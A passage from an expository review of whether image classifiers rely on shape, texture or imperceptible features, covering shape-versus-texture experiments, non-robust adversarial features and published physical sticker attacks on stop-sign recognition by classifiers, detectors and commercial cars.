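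Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of the blur and the distortion and compared the two wherever their SDI values overlapped. At similar values, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. The researchers therefore conclude that the CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues had concluded.

### Did the matching reverse the result?

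The name of the index suggests that the matching made the difference. But Jiang and colleagues also report a simpler comparison, with one setting for each operation and no matching at all. The figures are the percentage of accuracy kept:

| Network | Blur | Grid distortion | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64% | 72% | 88% |
| ConvNeXt | 64% | 75% | 90% |
| EfficientNet | 75% | 73% | 94% |
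| InceptionV3 | 67% | 70% | 90% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71% | 72% | 95% |
| Average of five transformers | 84% | 84% | 96% |

Before the researchers matched the damage, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blur, although for MobileNetV4 the difference was only about one percentage point. Matching changed which operation did more harm only for EfficientNet. Much of the reversal therefore seems to come from the new operations. ResNet-50 lost 28% of its accuracy from grid distortion, whereas the basic ResNet-50 had lost 72% from shuffling on the 6 by 6 grid. It lost 36% from blur, compared with 20% from the bilateral filter. The two teams may have used different trained copies or scoring methods, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

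Gaussian blur is also a doubtful way of removing texture, because it softens edges too. Gradient correlation, one of the edge scores, compares the brightness changes across an altered picture with those in the original. It fell to 0.57 in Jiang and colleagues' test of blur. Burgert and colleagues had measured almost the same value for blur at that strength, and 0.86 for the bilateral filter. So a network that relied on fine contours and not on texture would do badly on the blurred images. On a distant stop sign 20 pixels wide, each letter is at most 5 pixels across, and a blur of this strength would merge its strokes. A drop in accuracy caused by losing the word would then look like one caused by losing texture.

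Grid distortion has the opposite weakness. It bends edges without removing them and keeps the parts of an object next to their proper neighbours. A stop sign's sides would become wavy, but it would keep its white border, the order of its letters and a roughly round outline.

The index is calculated from handcrafted measurements, and distortions that damage these equally may not equally damage the features a CNN has learned to use. It can also give the same value to different kinds of damage. In the example above, blur drew the two groups of signs together. If distortion instead moved the stop signs to 8 and 12 and the warning signs to 0 and 4, the groups would be as far apart as they were before distortion but more spread out, and the SDI would again be 0.75.

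Some damage would leave the SDI at 0. Suppose an operation halves every position, so that the stop signs move to 4.5 and 5.5 and the warning signs to 0.5 and 1.5. Both kinds of scatter fall to a quarter of their previous values, so J stays at 16 and the SDI is 0. But a classifier that had learned to label anything above 6 a stop sign would now miss both stop signs. Blur weakens fine detail everywhere, so it might have a similar effect on a network trained on sharp photographs. If so, the SDI would understate the harm from blur and make the network look more reliant on texture than it is.

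The SDI may also count the loss of accidental details in individual photographs as a loss of category information. The procedure separates the categories using up to 512 combinations of measurements, fitted to the same 800 clean images that serve as the standard of comparison. With only 50 images in each category, the fit may rely partly on those details. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, which suggests that the trends don't depend on the SDI's formula. They could still depend on the features and the small set of images.

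Jiang and colleagues partly accept this, saying that their conclusion holds only for the operations, networks, images and reference features they tested, and that matching doesn't guarantee a clean separation of shape from texture. Their objection to the earlier study is still sound, because accuracy losses from shuffling and from smoothing aren't on the same scale. The figures of 28% and 80% therefore can't by themselves establish that shape matters more than texture.

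### Common ground

The two studies agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both distinguish preference from reliance. In both, every network lost less accuracy from greyscale than from reduced texture, and the transformers generally lost less than the older CNNs. The basic CNNs in both studies lost a substantial share of their accuracy whether the researchers disrupted shape or texture, so neither study supports the idea that a CNN uses only texture or only shape.

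The results can also be explained by the size of the features each change removes, rather than by "shape" or "texture". Blurring, which removes structure a few pixels across, reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by about a third. Shuffling on the 6 by 6 grid, which breaks up anything wider than about 37 pixels, reduced it by more than two thirds, partly because of the false edges. Shuffling on the 3 by 3 grid and smooth warping mostly preserve medium-sized parts, and both reduced accuracy less than the finer shuffling. A network that relied on short contours and medium-sized parts would produce this pattern, and whether that counts as using shape depends partly on how shape is defined.

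### Later tests

Kim and colleagues ran Burgert and colleagues' suppression test on versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. They expected training methods that discourage the use of texture to increase the preference for shape. Their own test showed this increase for all four groups of such methods, but the suppression test did not show the expected pattern. They treat this as a fault in the suppression test.

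That inference is weaker than it looks, because training can change which cue a network follows when two conflict without changing how much it depends on either. The results from the network trained on repainted images suggest this, so a test of reliance that showed no shift might be right. Kim and colleagues agree with Burgert and colleagues on the main point, since their own test found no strong preference for texture in the ordinary ResNet-50.

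Networks that prefer shape more strongly sometimes also rely on it more. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary photographs and made it partly imitate a second network that had learned from event-camera recordings of the same pictures. Event cameras record changes in brightness, so they pick up edges better than uniform surfaces. The imitating network had a much higher shape bias than an ordinary ResNet-34. Its accuracy also fell more steeply as the researchers cut images into finer grids and shuffled the pieces, as expected if it relied more on intact shapes. Kihara and colleagues nonetheless follow Burgert and colleagues in describing the higher shape bias only as a change of preference, and they treat the two kinds of test as complementary.

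Their greyscale results are useful because they cover the whole ImageNet validation set, not only images that were easy for a network. Without colour, the accuracy of the network trained with event data fell from 69.7% to 64.6%, which is 93% of its original level. The ordinary ResNet-34 fell from 73.9% to 62.4%, or 84% of its original level. Its proportional loss was twice what Burgert and colleagues found for the basic ResNet-50 on their 800 selected photographs.

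## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Greyscale, blurring and shuffling remove cues that people can see, but a classifier may also use patterns that are too faint or too fine for people to notice. Most of the evidence for such patterns comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model give the wrong label. The original and altered pictures can look the same to a person. If an altered photograph of a stop sign keeps its octagon, its red and its word but the label changes to "speed limit", the change does not show that the classifier never used the octagon.

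### Useful features and robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces this fragility to the images as well as the networks. It argues that photographs contain faint patterns that really predict the label. Networks learn these patterns because using them lowers the penalty during training, and a small change to the pixels can reverse them.

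Their definitions cover a problem with two classes. Let the label y be +1 for a stop sign and −1 for any other sign. A feature f is any calculation that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over all the images is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an opponent has made the most damaging change δ that the rules allow, such as shifting each pixel value by at most 2 on the scale from 0 to 255:

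average of [the lowest y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but the opponent can push the second average below zero. Suppose a feature is +1 on every stop sign and −1 on every other sign, so the first average is 1. If the allowed changes can move the feature by at most 0.3, the second average is 0.7 and the feature is robust. If they can move it by as much as 1.5, the second average is −0.5 and the feature is non-robust.

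Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on which changes the researchers allow. The definitions also don't require a robust feature to be based on shape. The red of a stop sign is very robust, because shifting each pixel value by 2 cannot turn a red sign yellow.

### Ten thousand weak clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy problem to show how a classifier can gain accuracy from features that are almost worthless individually. The problem has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly on the label's side of zero. If that mean is 0.02 from zero, a single weak feature has the right sign only 50.8% of the time.

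The average of 10,000 weak features is far more reliable. Averaging leaves the mean at 0.02 but divides the standard deviation by √10,000, reducing it to 0.01. The mean is now two standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign 97.7% of the time, making it more accurate than the strong feature.

If an opponent shifts every weak feature by 0.04 against the label, the mean moves from 0.02 to −0.02, and the average has the right sign only 2.3% of the time. The shift is tiny compared with the random variation in each feature, and it would not change the sign of the strong feature, which would have to move by more than 1.

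Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in their problem, any classifier that is right 99% of the time on unaltered data is right at most 19% of the time against an opponent who can make shifts of this relative size. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches a compatible result for another family of models, in which the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes entirely from the non-robust features.

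A photograph has thousands of pixel values, so a weak pattern spread across all of them could play the part of the weak features. It could also carry real information about a stop sign. Cameras often save pictures in a compressed form, which leaves faint ripples beside sharp edges. White letters on a red face have many sharp edges, and a plain yellow sign has few. A classifier that averaged the ripples over the whole sign could learn whether it had lettering, even if no single ripple was visible. (This is an invented example, and nobody seems to have tested it on signs.)

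Tsipras and colleagues suggest that such brittle features may be one reason models beat people on some benchmarks, as CNNs did on the German traffic sign benchmark.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain useful, non-robust features. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten classes.
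2. They picked a wrong class for each training image and altered the pixels slightly until the network gave the image that class.
3. They relabelled the altered image with the wrong class, so that a picture of a bird might now carry the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

The alterations were small enough that, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, they would change each number by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. To a person, the new training images look mislabelled and useless for learning to recognise a cat.

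When the researchers chose the wrong classes at random, the new network nevertheless labelled 63.3% of the normal test images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%. When they repeated the experiment with nine groups of animals from ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after ordinary training.

In a stricter version, they chose the wrong class by a fixed rule, so every bird was labelled "cat" and every deer "dog". A network could fit this training set by learning that things that look like birds are called cats, which would make it wrong on every normal picture of a bird. It could also learn the faint pattern that the first network associated with cats, which would help it on normal pictures of cats. Accuracy on normal pictures was 43.7% for CIFAR-10 and 64.4% for the animals, so the networks must have learned a good deal from the faint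 patterns even though a visible cue was available.

This is strong evidence that ordinary photographs contain such patterns and that networks can learn them, but weaker evidence about how much an ordinary network depends on them. The researchers altered each image until the first network gave it the new label, so the "cat" pattern may have been stronger in the altered bird photographs than in normal photographs of cats.

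### Taking the fragile patterns out

The second experiment took the opposite approach, starting with adversarial training. For each image, this procedure searches for the small change that most increases the penalty, then adjusts the weights to lower the penalty on the changed image. A network trained this way can make little use of patterns that a small change would reverse.

Ilyas and colleagues used such a network to build a new training set. For each original image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same numbers for both. The result should contain the features that the robust network uses and little else that predicts the label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they built another set with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The table gives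 accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test images and on the same images after attacks of two sizes:

| How the network was trained | Normal images | Smaller attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, images built with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
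| Ordinary training, images built with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

In the third row, the training method was ordinary, but changing the images alone raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. Part of the fragility must therefore come from what the images contain.

The same row is also evidence that networks don't need invisible patterns. With most of the fragile patterns gone, a network still labelled 85.4% of normal images correctly, about ten percentage points less than before. Robust features are sufficient for most of these photographs, but the result doesn't measure how much of that accuracy came from shape and how much from robust colours.

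### Coarse shading and fine detail

Splitting a picture by scale is another way to look for invisible cues. Any picture is a sum of striped wave patterns, from broad, gradual shading (low frequencies) to stripes that alternate every pixel or two (high frequencies). Removing the highest frequencies from a photograph often leaves the object easy to recognise.

In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) tested networks on CIFAR-10 images filtered to keep only low frequencies, meaning waves that repeat up to about 11 times across the 32-pixel image. A 200-layer network trained on normal images misclassified 5.2% of normal test images and 23.4% of filtered ones. Another network was trained on images from which the researchers had deleted a random tenth of the frequencies. Its error rose from 5.9% on similar images to 34.2% on the low-frequency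 ones. Making the networks deeper hardly helped.

House numbers are closer to road signs, since both are mostly printed characters. On a set of house-number photographs, low-frequency filtering raised the error of the same type of network from 1.9% to 8.3%.

Jo and Bengio's figures don't fully support their conclusion that CNNs tend to learn surface statistics of images instead of abstract concepts. The network trained on normal CIFAR-10 images still labelled more than three quarters of the filtered ones correctly, so it can't have depended entirely on fine detail. Filtering also adds faint artefacts that the network had never seen, much as shuffling patches adds false edges. When they trained a network on a mixture of normal and filtered images, the accuracy gap shrank to about 2 points. This shows that the coarse information was enough to classify the images once the network had learned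 to use it, although Jo and Bengio interpret the smaller gap as the result of superficial practice with the filters.

Newer work finds a smaller effect on larger photographs. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), heavy low-frequency filtering reduced a standard model's accuracy by about 7% on ImageNet-sized images. The reduction was only about 1% after training that discouraged sensitivity to high frequencies.

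*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) shows eight CIFAR-10 images that an 18-layer CNN labelled correctly. The network also gave the right label to the high-frequency part of each image alone, which people can barely make out, but the wrong label to the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original. The researchers selected these images to illustrate the effect, so the images don't show how often it happens.

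A second experiment in the same paper points the other way. Wang and colleagues trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies, with the dividing line in four different places, and tested them on normal images:

| Dividing line (waves across the image) | Trained on low frequencies only | Trained on high frequencies only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
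| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

With ten classes, most of the high-frequency results are close to guessing. The low frequencies are clearly more useful for recognising normal pictures, and Wang and colleagues found that networks learn them first. The comparison slightly disadvantages the high frequencies, because a network trained only on fine detail has never learned to handle the strong coarse shading in a normal photograph.

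Neither study separates shape from other cues. A filter that removes high frequencies also softens outlines, as Gaussian blur does, so a network that lost accuracy on filtered stop signs might have been using the sign's octagonal outline.

Jo and Bengio also cite a traffic-sign result from Hosseini and Poovendran, who found that CNNs trained on the German signs did poorly on negatives, in which bright and dark are swapped. A negative keeps every edge in place, so those networks must have used more than edge positions. But people also find negatives harder to recognise, as Jo and Bengio point out, and the colour of a sign is a legitimate cue.

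### Leaks and bugs

In 2019, the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, along with replies. One objection was that the relabelled images might contain faint traces of visible cues. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated that these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that such leaks can happen and explain how. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature starts out unrelated to them, but the attack moves it 0.1 towards the new label, making it slightly predictive. If a fixed rule swaps the two labels, a cat labelled "dog" moves only from +1 to 0.9, so the feature still strongly indicates a cat,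 contrary to the new label. Leaks therefore can't explain the results with the fixed rule, so the lower figures of 43.7% and 64.4% are the better evidence.

Another objection was that some adversarial examples involve no useful pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built an attack that changed one network's label while ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random starts, kept the original label. The attack fooled its target almost every time but transferred to a newly trained network in less than 2% of cases. A standard attack transferred in 52% or 82% of cases, depending on how he limited the size of the change.

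Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. On normal test images, a network that had learned the faint pattern would give the true class. One that had learned the visible object would give the shifted class, such as "cat" for a bird:

| Attack used to make the training images | Gives the true class | Gives the shifted class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, change to each pixel limited | 23.7% | 40.4% |
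| Nakkiran's, change to each pixel limited | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, total change limited | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, total change limited | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new networks learned almost nothing about the true classes from his attack, so the changes it made were quirks of one network. With the standard attack, the networks learned from both the pattern and the object, and which had more influence depended on how the attack limited the changes.

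Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. Their thesis requires only that some do, because fixing the quirks would not remove those. They add that Nakkiran's result fits their account, since patterns that other networks don't share should not fool those networks or help train them. Both sides therefore agree that useful patterns and quirks exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls attacks that do not use predictive features "adversarial bugs".

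Nakkiran's criticism of the definition is harder to answer. He argues that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Suppose a network scores an image +1 if it contains an octagon and −1 if it doesn't, then adds 100 times the strength of a faint pattern that never occurs in ordinary photographs. On ordinary photographs, the total depends only on whether there is an octagon. But if an attacker adds the pattern at a strength of −0.02, the total for a stop sign falls from +1 to −1. By the definition, the total is a useful, non-robust feature, although all its useful information is about shape.

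Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that their experiments rule them out as the explanation. An attack on this feature would alter only the useless part, and a network trained on the relabelled images would learn nothing that helped it with normal ones. This defends the experiments well, but it doesn't help someone who knows only that a classifier is fragile and wants to know what it measures.

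### Patterns that depend on how a network learns

If a faint pattern carries real information about cats, a network should be able to use it however it learns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four training methods. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, networks learned from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches or removing added noise. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned.

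Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using Ilyas and colleagues' procedure. For each of four learning methods, they divided the accuracy after training on one of these versions by the accuracy after training on the original images, and they took the lowest ratio as the score. Robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust ones 0.307. Similarly, attacks transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks that had learned by different methods. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

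Taking the lowest of four ratios is a strict standard. If the original accuracy were 90%, a ratio of 0.307 would still mean 28% accuracy, which is low but well above guessing. Stop-sign classifiers also normally learn from labels, the only method for which the non-robust features worked well. The result is a good reason to doubt that these patterns are part of what makes something a cat, but it isn't a good reason to doubt that ordinary classifiers use them.

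Li and colleagues also cast doubt on the other half of the original case. They built robust images with their own networks, then trained a network on those images with labels. Under a stronger attack that could change each pixel by up to 4 out of 255, the trained network's accuracy was only about 12%. Changing the images alone may therefore protect a network less than the earlier table suggests.

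### Artefacts, and what people can see

A predictive pattern may still be spurious. The philosopher Cameron Buckner considers this possibility in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which calls for a theory of artefacts in deep learning. He accepts that the features behind adversarial examples help to label new photographs, so they are more than accidents of one training set. People may miss them because human vision is less acute or can't take in fine patterns spread over a whole image.

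Real properties of a stop sign are sometimes hard to tell apart from artefacts. The glint of the sign's sheeting would be a real property, even if it was too fine to see, while a dead pixel in the camera would be an artefact unconnected to the sign. The compression ripples in the earlier example fall in between, because the camera's software produces them but the letters determine where they appear. A classifier that used them would be responding indirectly to the lettering, and would fail on uncompressed images.

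People can perceive some of these patterns when asked to look for them. Buckner describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and chose the label that a computer was most likely to give. For most of the images, they chose correctly well above chance. This doesn't show that they would notice the patterns unprompted, or that the patterns would change their own answer.

Nakkiran suggests why people might partly understand some attacks. Aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky, so an attack that makes a classifier label a dog an "aeroplane" may well make the picture slightly bluer. Similarly, an attack on a stop sign might shift its red slightly towards the yellow of a warning sign, which would be a faint version of an ordinary cue.

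### Unaltered photographs

The attacks above all use deliberately altered images. For an ordinary stop sign, it matters more whether fragile patterns affect how classifiers label unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of normal test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the standard models.

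Such a set is not surprising. If one model is right on 95% of images and another on 90%, and their errors are unrelated, the weaker model alone will be right on 4.5% of the images. The explanation therefore depends on the paper's further evidence about the mechanism. If the explanation is correct, fragile patterns sometimes cause errors on ordinary photographs as well as helping models label images correctly.

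*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends this research beyond everyday objects and describes the features as noise-like when isolated. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes fragility to superposition inside the network, meaning that the network represents more features than it has units to keep them apart. On that view, a small change to an image could disturb a sensible feature through other features that share its units.

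### From a flipped label to a claim about shape

The tempting argument about the altered stop sign can now be set out in full:

1. A change too small to see turns the label "stop sign" into a wrong one.
2. The change leaves the octagon intact.
3. A classifier that used the octagon would keep the label as long as the octagon was intact.
4. Therefore the classifier does not use the octagon.

People who make this argument usually leave out premise 3, which is false. A classifier can use the octagon along with other cues. In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the best possible classifier adds up the evidence from all the features. The strong feature contributes about 3 points to the score and the 10,000 weak ones together typically contribute about 8. This classifier is right 99.2% of the time, and would still be right 95% of the time with the weak features erased. But if an opponent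 shifts each weak feature by 0.04 against the label, their combined contribution changes from 8 points to −8, which outweighs the strong feature and reduces accuracy to about 10%.

A classifier can be fragile even when it has only one cue to use. Nakkiran made a set of images that were all black or all white, with slight random noise in the pixels, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. Only overall brightness carried information about the label. A simple classifier could use it so reliably that fooling it would require changing each pixel by most of the distance between grey and white. But when he trained an 18-layer CNN until it had memorised the wrong labels too, a change about a ninetieth of that size reversed its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped the training early, the network was robust. The fragility came from memorising the wrong labels rather than from a hidden pattern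 in the images.

Premise 3 would also prove too much. An invisible change leaves the red and the word intact as well as the octagon, so the same argument would show that the classifier uses none of them. That is hard to square with the removal experiments, in which networks lost accuracy when the researchers took away colour or broke up the parts of an object. (Stickers on a real stop sign are a different matter, because they are visible and can cover part of the word.)

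If a change to an image flips its label, the score depends on something the change altered. To find out how much the octagon matters, researchers would have to remove the fragile patterns from photographs of stop signs and measure the remaining accuracy, then alter the octagon while keeping the red colour and the word "STOP".

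## Is the right shape enough? Stop signs with stickers

A classifier that identified American stop signs by their outline alone would label any intact octagon a stop sign, whatever was stuck on its face. Researchers have tested this with stickers that people can easily see and that leave the outline whole.

### A stop sign labelled "Speed Limit 45"

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They had trained a small CNN on the 17 most common types of sign in LISA, and it labelled 91% of the test images correctly. It also labelled the stop sign correctly in every photograph they took of it without stickers. With the stickers on, it labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The researchers then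 filmed the stickered sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour and ran the CNN on every tenth frame. It labelled 84.8% of those frames "Speed Limit 45".

They had picked that label in advance and designed the stickers with full access to the network. The result therefore shows what a well-informed attacker can do, but it is little evidence of how well the network handles ordinary graffiti.

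They also tried a different set of stickers, a printed poster of a faded-looking stop sign that covered the whole face, and a second classifier. This one had learned the German signs of GTSRB, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and it labelled 99.4% of the researchers' own 181 photographs of stop signs correctly. The table shows how often each alteration produced the intended speed limit label:

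| Alteration | Classifier | Still photographs | Frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers resembling abstract art | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American signs | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Poster of a faded stop sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Each figure for still photographs comes from 15 positions, so 80% means 12 photographs. With the graffiti stickers, the first classifier still labelled the sign "stop" in four photographs. From 15 feet away, the second gave "stop" a probability of 90% at an angle of 15 degrees, but gave "Speed Limit 80" a probability of 98% straight on. A turn of 15 degrees makes an octagon look only about 3% narrower, so the outline was nearly the same in both pictures.

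For these two classifiers, then, an intact octagon was not enough.

### How much of "stop" was left

The first classifier still picked up some evidence of a stop sign. With the abstract stickers, it ranked "stop" second in 13 of the 15 photographs, with an average probability of 16% in those 13. If the probability were spread evenly over the 17 labels, each would get about 6%.

The probabilities also reveal how close the contest was. Under the standard formula that turns scores into probabilities, the gap between two labels' scores s is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities p:

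s(speed limit) − s(stop) = ln [p(speed limit) / p(stop)]

From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the network gave "Speed Limit 45" 37% and "stop" 31%, a logit gap of 0.18. From 15 feet straight on, it gave them 79% and 5%, a gap of 2.8. With a slightly weaker sticker pattern, the network would probably have labelled the first photograph "stop". The remaining evidence for "stop" could have come from the octagon, the red or the uncovered parts of the letters, and the probabilities don't show how much each contributed.

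A classifier can use the octagon and still misread a stop sign with stickers on it. In the earlier example, the octagon, the red and the word each add 2 points to the score for "stop", and the best rival, a speed limit label, scores 3. Stickers that hide the word lower the score for "stop" from 6 to 4, which still wins. If the edges of the stickers also resemble digits and add 2 points to the speed limit label, that label wins by 5 to 4, even though the octagon still supplies half of the score for "stop".

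The poster showed a stop sign with its lettering uncovered, yet the classifier gave it the wrong label every time, with an average probability of about 81%. Covering the word therefore can't be the only way to change the label. The poster is closer to the faint patterns discussed under non-robust features, except that it still worked after being printed and photographed.

Eykholt and colleagues also altered a Right Turn sign, which is a yellow diamond with a black arrow. They changed only the arrow, and the network labelled the sign "stop" in 11 of 15 photographs. The probabilities were low, between 13% and 52%, but "Right Turn" ranked second in only two of the 15. The diamond outline and the yellow had little influence on the answer. An octagonal outline was neither sufficient nor necessary for this network to label a sign "stop".

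### Cropped signs and whole streets

Eykholt and colleagues cropped every picture to the sign by hand before giving it to the network. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, replied that a car has to find the sign in a street first, so no car needs to classify a neatly cropped one. They ran two ready-made detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from an earlier version of the sticker study. Both detectors found the stop sign in all the photographs, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as real ones. The researchers gave no detection rates and thought the effect too strong to need a significance test.

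They offered several reasons for the difference. The classifiers' images were tightly cropped and resized, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the stickers fall on nearly the same pixels every time. Those images were also only 32 by 32 pixels, whereas each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64. A detector also places its box around the sign imprecisely, which shifts the sticker pattern inside the box, and it can use the sign's surroundings.

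Precise cropping made the stickers more effective, but they could work without it. When Eykholt and colleagues later cropped the pictures at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the first classifier gave the label the attackers intended in 70% of cases on average, and a wrong label of any kind in 90%.

A simpler explanation for the detectors' success is that the researchers had designed the stickers for a different network. YOLO had also been trained on the COCO categories, so it could not output "Speed Limit 45" and only had to output "stop sign" rather than no label. Its success is therefore poor evidence that detectors rely more on the octagon than classifiers do. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical sign.

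That changed quickly. According to Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Lu and two of the same co-authors managed to hide stop signs from a detector later in 2017, and Eykholt's team did so in 2018. Zhao and colleagues followed in 2019 and Jia and colleagues in 2022. Wang and colleagues reproduced the last three of these attacks, printed the patterns and tested them outdoors, each against a version of YOLO that its designer had full access to. The table shows the percentage of frames in which the detector missed the stop sign:

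| Distance | Eykholt's team, 2018 | Zhao's team, 2019 | Jia's team, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |

An intact octagon is therefore not always enough for a detector either. Whether a detector recognises a stickered octagon can also depend on distance. A detector could miss a sign in almost every frame at 25 metres but find the same sign, with the same stickers, in nine frames out of ten at 7 metres. The three attacks used different versions of YOLO, so the columns don't show which pattern is strongest.

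### Bags, bent poles and the point of the experiment

Somebody who wants to cause a crash has little reason to use stickers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that an attacker could cover the sign with a picture of another one, put a bag over it or knock it down. All of these need less skill than computing a sticker pattern, and knocking the sign down works whatever the light or the camera angle. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, and detectors sometimes miss undamaged ones, so the designers of a self-driving car have to deal with absent and undetected signs anyway.

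This security argument weakens the claim that stickers pose a special danger on the road, but it doesn't make them less useful as an experiment. A bag hides the octagon, the red and the word together, so a detector's failure to find the bagged sign doesn't show which of them it uses. People would miss the bagged sign too, but they can still read a stickered one, which makes a detector's failure on it more informative.

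### Four cars on a parking roof

Before 2024, researchers had tried such attacks on very few commercial cars. Wang and colleagues list two studies that tested one car each, including one that showed printed images to a Tesla. Wang and colleagues then tested four models from best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, including one that could recognise both. The team put the signs on the roof of a parking structure and drove towards them at 5 miles an hour.

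All the cars displayed the clean signs in every run. The stop sign stood on a parking roof, not at a road junction, which is slight evidence that the cars can recognise a stop sign outside its usual surroundings. No map could have listed the signs there, so the cars must have recognised them by camera.

The researchers tried three kinds of sticker attack, each in two versions, one for each of two publicly available detectors. They tested these on five pairings of car and sign, running each of the 30 combinations three times. In 28 of the 30, the stickers had no effect. The other two worked in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. That car still recognised speed limit signs under every attack.

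The overall success rate of 6.7% is far below the 51.6% average that the original papers reported for patterns tested on detectors they weren't designed for. For stop signs alone, the rate is 2 in 12, or about 17%. Since the researchers did not have access to the cars' software, the 28 failures show mainly that patterns made for one network often don't work on another, and they are not evidence that the cars relied on the octagon.

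Many cars also store the signs they detect. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a car can display a stop sign that its camera recognised only briefly. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars had stored the sign and still acted on it after 60 seconds.

To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work during the whole approach. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches of road, each long enough for the car to recognise and store the sign, and the detector misses the sign in stretch i with probability x_i. If the stretches are independent,

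p(missed throughout) = x₁ · x₂ · … · x_m

A car with a 90% chance of missing the sign in each of five stretches misses it altogether 59% of the time. If the chance is 50% in each stretch, that falls to 3%. Wang and colleagues used a version of this formula to estimate how often two attacks would hide the sign for a whole approach. The attack by Eykholt's team hid the sign in 57% of frames on average, which gave an estimate of 6.6% of approaches. The attack by Zhao's team hid it in 87% of frames, which gave 45%. These estimates are probably too low, because successive views of a sign look much alike, so a detector that misses it in one stretch is more likely to miss it in the next.

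A correct dashboard display is therefore weak evidence about the network, which could have missed the stickered sign in nearly every frame and recognised it once. The two successful attacks are stronger evidence, because the car they fooled was one of the three with a memory. Its system must have failed to register the stop sign at every point on the approach, three times in a row, with the octagon in full view. Even then, an outsider can't tell whether the network missed the sign or the software discarded a detection as too uncertain.

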